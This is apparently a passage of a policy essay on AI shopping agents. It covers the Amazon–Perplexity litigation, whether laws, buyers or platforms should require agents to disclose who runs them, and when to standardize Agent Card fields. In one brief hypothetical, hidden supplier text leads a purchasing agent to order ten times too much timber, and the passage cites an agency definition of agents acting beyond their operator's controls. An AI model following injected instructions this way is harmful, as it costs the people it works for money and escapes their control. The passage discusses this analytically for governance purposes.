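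On 10 September, the appeals court refused Amazon's renewed bid to have Perplexity barred, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint alleging that Perplexity had told the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's AI, from its store.

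The lower court heard Perplexity's request to dismiss the new complaint on 20 November, and the judge suggested that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had cut parts of the complaint but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August opinion described an assistant that works through a browser on the user's computer, so a version that reached Amazon another way might get a different result.

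In *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, published by the trade publication PPC Land, Rijo (2026) concludes from the August ruling that retailers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". That goes further than the ruling, which dealt with two laws at an early stage of one case. A store also doesn't need a statute to block an agent it can recognise, as Amazon did with Muse. The ruling matters most when a store can't tell an agent from a customer and wants a court to stop the agent's developer.

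If Maria used such an assistant in her own browser, the marketplace might likewise struggle to sue the assistant's developer under the hacking law for failing to announce it. The marketplace could still write a rule about agents into Maria's contract and close her account if she broke it, but it would have to notice the assistant first.

### Law, procurement and terms of access

A standards body can't make the furniture maker fill in a posture report, but a legislature, a customer or a platform can:

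| Route | Who sets the rule | Who has to follow it | Usual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | A legislature or regulator | Companies within its jurisdiction | A fine or an order to stop |
| Procurement | A buyer | Companies that want to sell to it | Loss of the contract |
| Terms of access | A platform | Its account holders and business partners | Reduced access or a closed account |

A law covers the most companies, including those that would rather not disclose anything. But it takes years to write and is hard to correct. If a legislature had required Agent Cards in 2025, the law might have specified the old `url` field, which version 1.0 of A2A replaced a few months later. A law can avoid this problem by stating what companies must disclose and leaving the format to a standard. A law is also hard to enforce against an anonymous agent run from another country.

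Procurement is well suited to obtaining the information that platforms find hardest to get. The furniture maker rents its agent software from a vendor that may keep its security tests private. The marketplace can't insist on seeing them because it isn't the vendor's customer, but the furniture maker can refuse to sign a contract without them. A small company may have little bargaining power, but a government or a large bank that makes the same demand can get the vendor to change the product for all its customers.

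Buyers can also make voluntary guidance binding on their suppliers. The US Defense Department did this with NIST's SP 800-171, a set of security requirements its contractors must follow when they handle certain sensitive information. A government could do the same with NIST's future practice guide for agents.

Platforms can require disclosure fastest through their terms of access. The marketplace could announce in January that every agent needs a signed card and a posture report by March. The furniture maker would probably comply, because it already has an account and wants larger order limits. An agent that uses a person's login could ignore the rule until somebody noticed. The rule would therefore mostly burden honest operators, unless compliance brought them something useful, such as an order limit of €5,000 instead of €500.

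A large platform can also misuse its terms. It might demand information that helps it compete with an agent's developer, or cite security as a reason to exclude agents that skip its advertisements. Perplexity accuses Amazon of the second, and Amazon says it is protecting its customers. Flanagan notes that an agent that finds a product without showing its user advertisements challenges some existing business models. When the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on Comet, it wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

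A platform would be in a stronger position if it published its requirements, applied them equally to its own agents, and could explain how it used each field. The marketplace could justify a demand to know who runs an agent, because it needs a company to contact about bad orders, but it would find it harder to justify demanding the instructions Maria gave her agent.

### When platforms ask for different formats

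If each platform sets its own terms, a developer may have to describe the same agent many times. If 200 developers each deal with 50 platforms that all use different formats, they have to build 10,000 connections between their records and the platforms' forms. With one common format, each developer and each platform builds one connection, for a total of 250.

Separate formats also cause errors. Suppose the furniture maker reports to five platforms that a clerk approves orders above €400, then raises the threshold to €600 but forgets to update one of the reports. That platform now has a false statement. The furniture maker can avoid this by keeping one internal record and using software to generate all five reports from it.

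That software can rename a field, but it can't always reconcile different definitions. For example, two platforms may both ask whether an agent has had an incident but mean different things by "incident". In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published a definition of an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's controls. Their document treats actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. If a supplier's hidden text made the purchasing agent order ten times too much timber, the furniture maker could truthfully answer "no" to a platform that used this definition, but would have to answer "yes" to one that asked about any security incident.

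The agencies wrote their definition for organisations that train or evaluate agents, so it wasn't designed for a marketplace's form. A platform that borrowed the term without reading the definition would misunderstand the answers it received. A shared format therefore has to define what each field includes as well as name it.

Developers may respond to conflicting demands by serving only the largest platforms. Smaller platforms could then copy the large platforms' formats to avoid losing agents, which would make those formats standard in practice. This would quickly reduce the number of formats, but the fields would reflect what a few large companies wanted to know.

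### Converging early or waiting

The case for agreeing early is that formats become harder to change as more companies build on them. Before the IETF wrote its requirements for checking laptops, vendors had built systems that didn't work together well. Few public Agent Cards exist yet, so a new field would be easy to add now. Early agreement would also give smaller companies a say before the largest platforms decide the matter through their own terms.

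The case for waiting is that people still disagree about basic questions. IETF participants have argued over whether an agent is a workload, and there is no agreed answer to NIST's question about which metadata is essential. Nobody has shown that platforms make better decisions when they receive fuller declarations. A standard for posture reports could also fail as P3P did if platforms couldn't check the answers.

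A rough calculation can help decide which fields are ready to standardize. Suppose another year without a common format for a group of fields would cost each company €3,000, and replacing a badly designed format later would cost it €20,000. For security scores, a year of experiments might lower the chance of a bad design from 40% to 20%. Waiting would then save each company €4,000 on average, €1,000 more than it costs. For the name and contact details of the company that runs an agent, a year might lower the chance only from 5% to 3%. Waiting would then save €400 on average, less than the €3,000 it costs.

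The figures are invented, but the difference between the two groups of fields is real. Platforms already know what they mean by an operator's name, a software version, a report date and an address for reporting problems, so they could agree on those fields now and leave room for extensions. They would need a common test before they could agree on a security tier or a reliability score.

Meanwhile, platforms can try out the less settled fields with a few partners. The marketplace could ask ten companies for the result of their last prompt-injection test and see whether the answers predict which agents cause trouble. If they don't, it can drop the field without changing a standard or a law.
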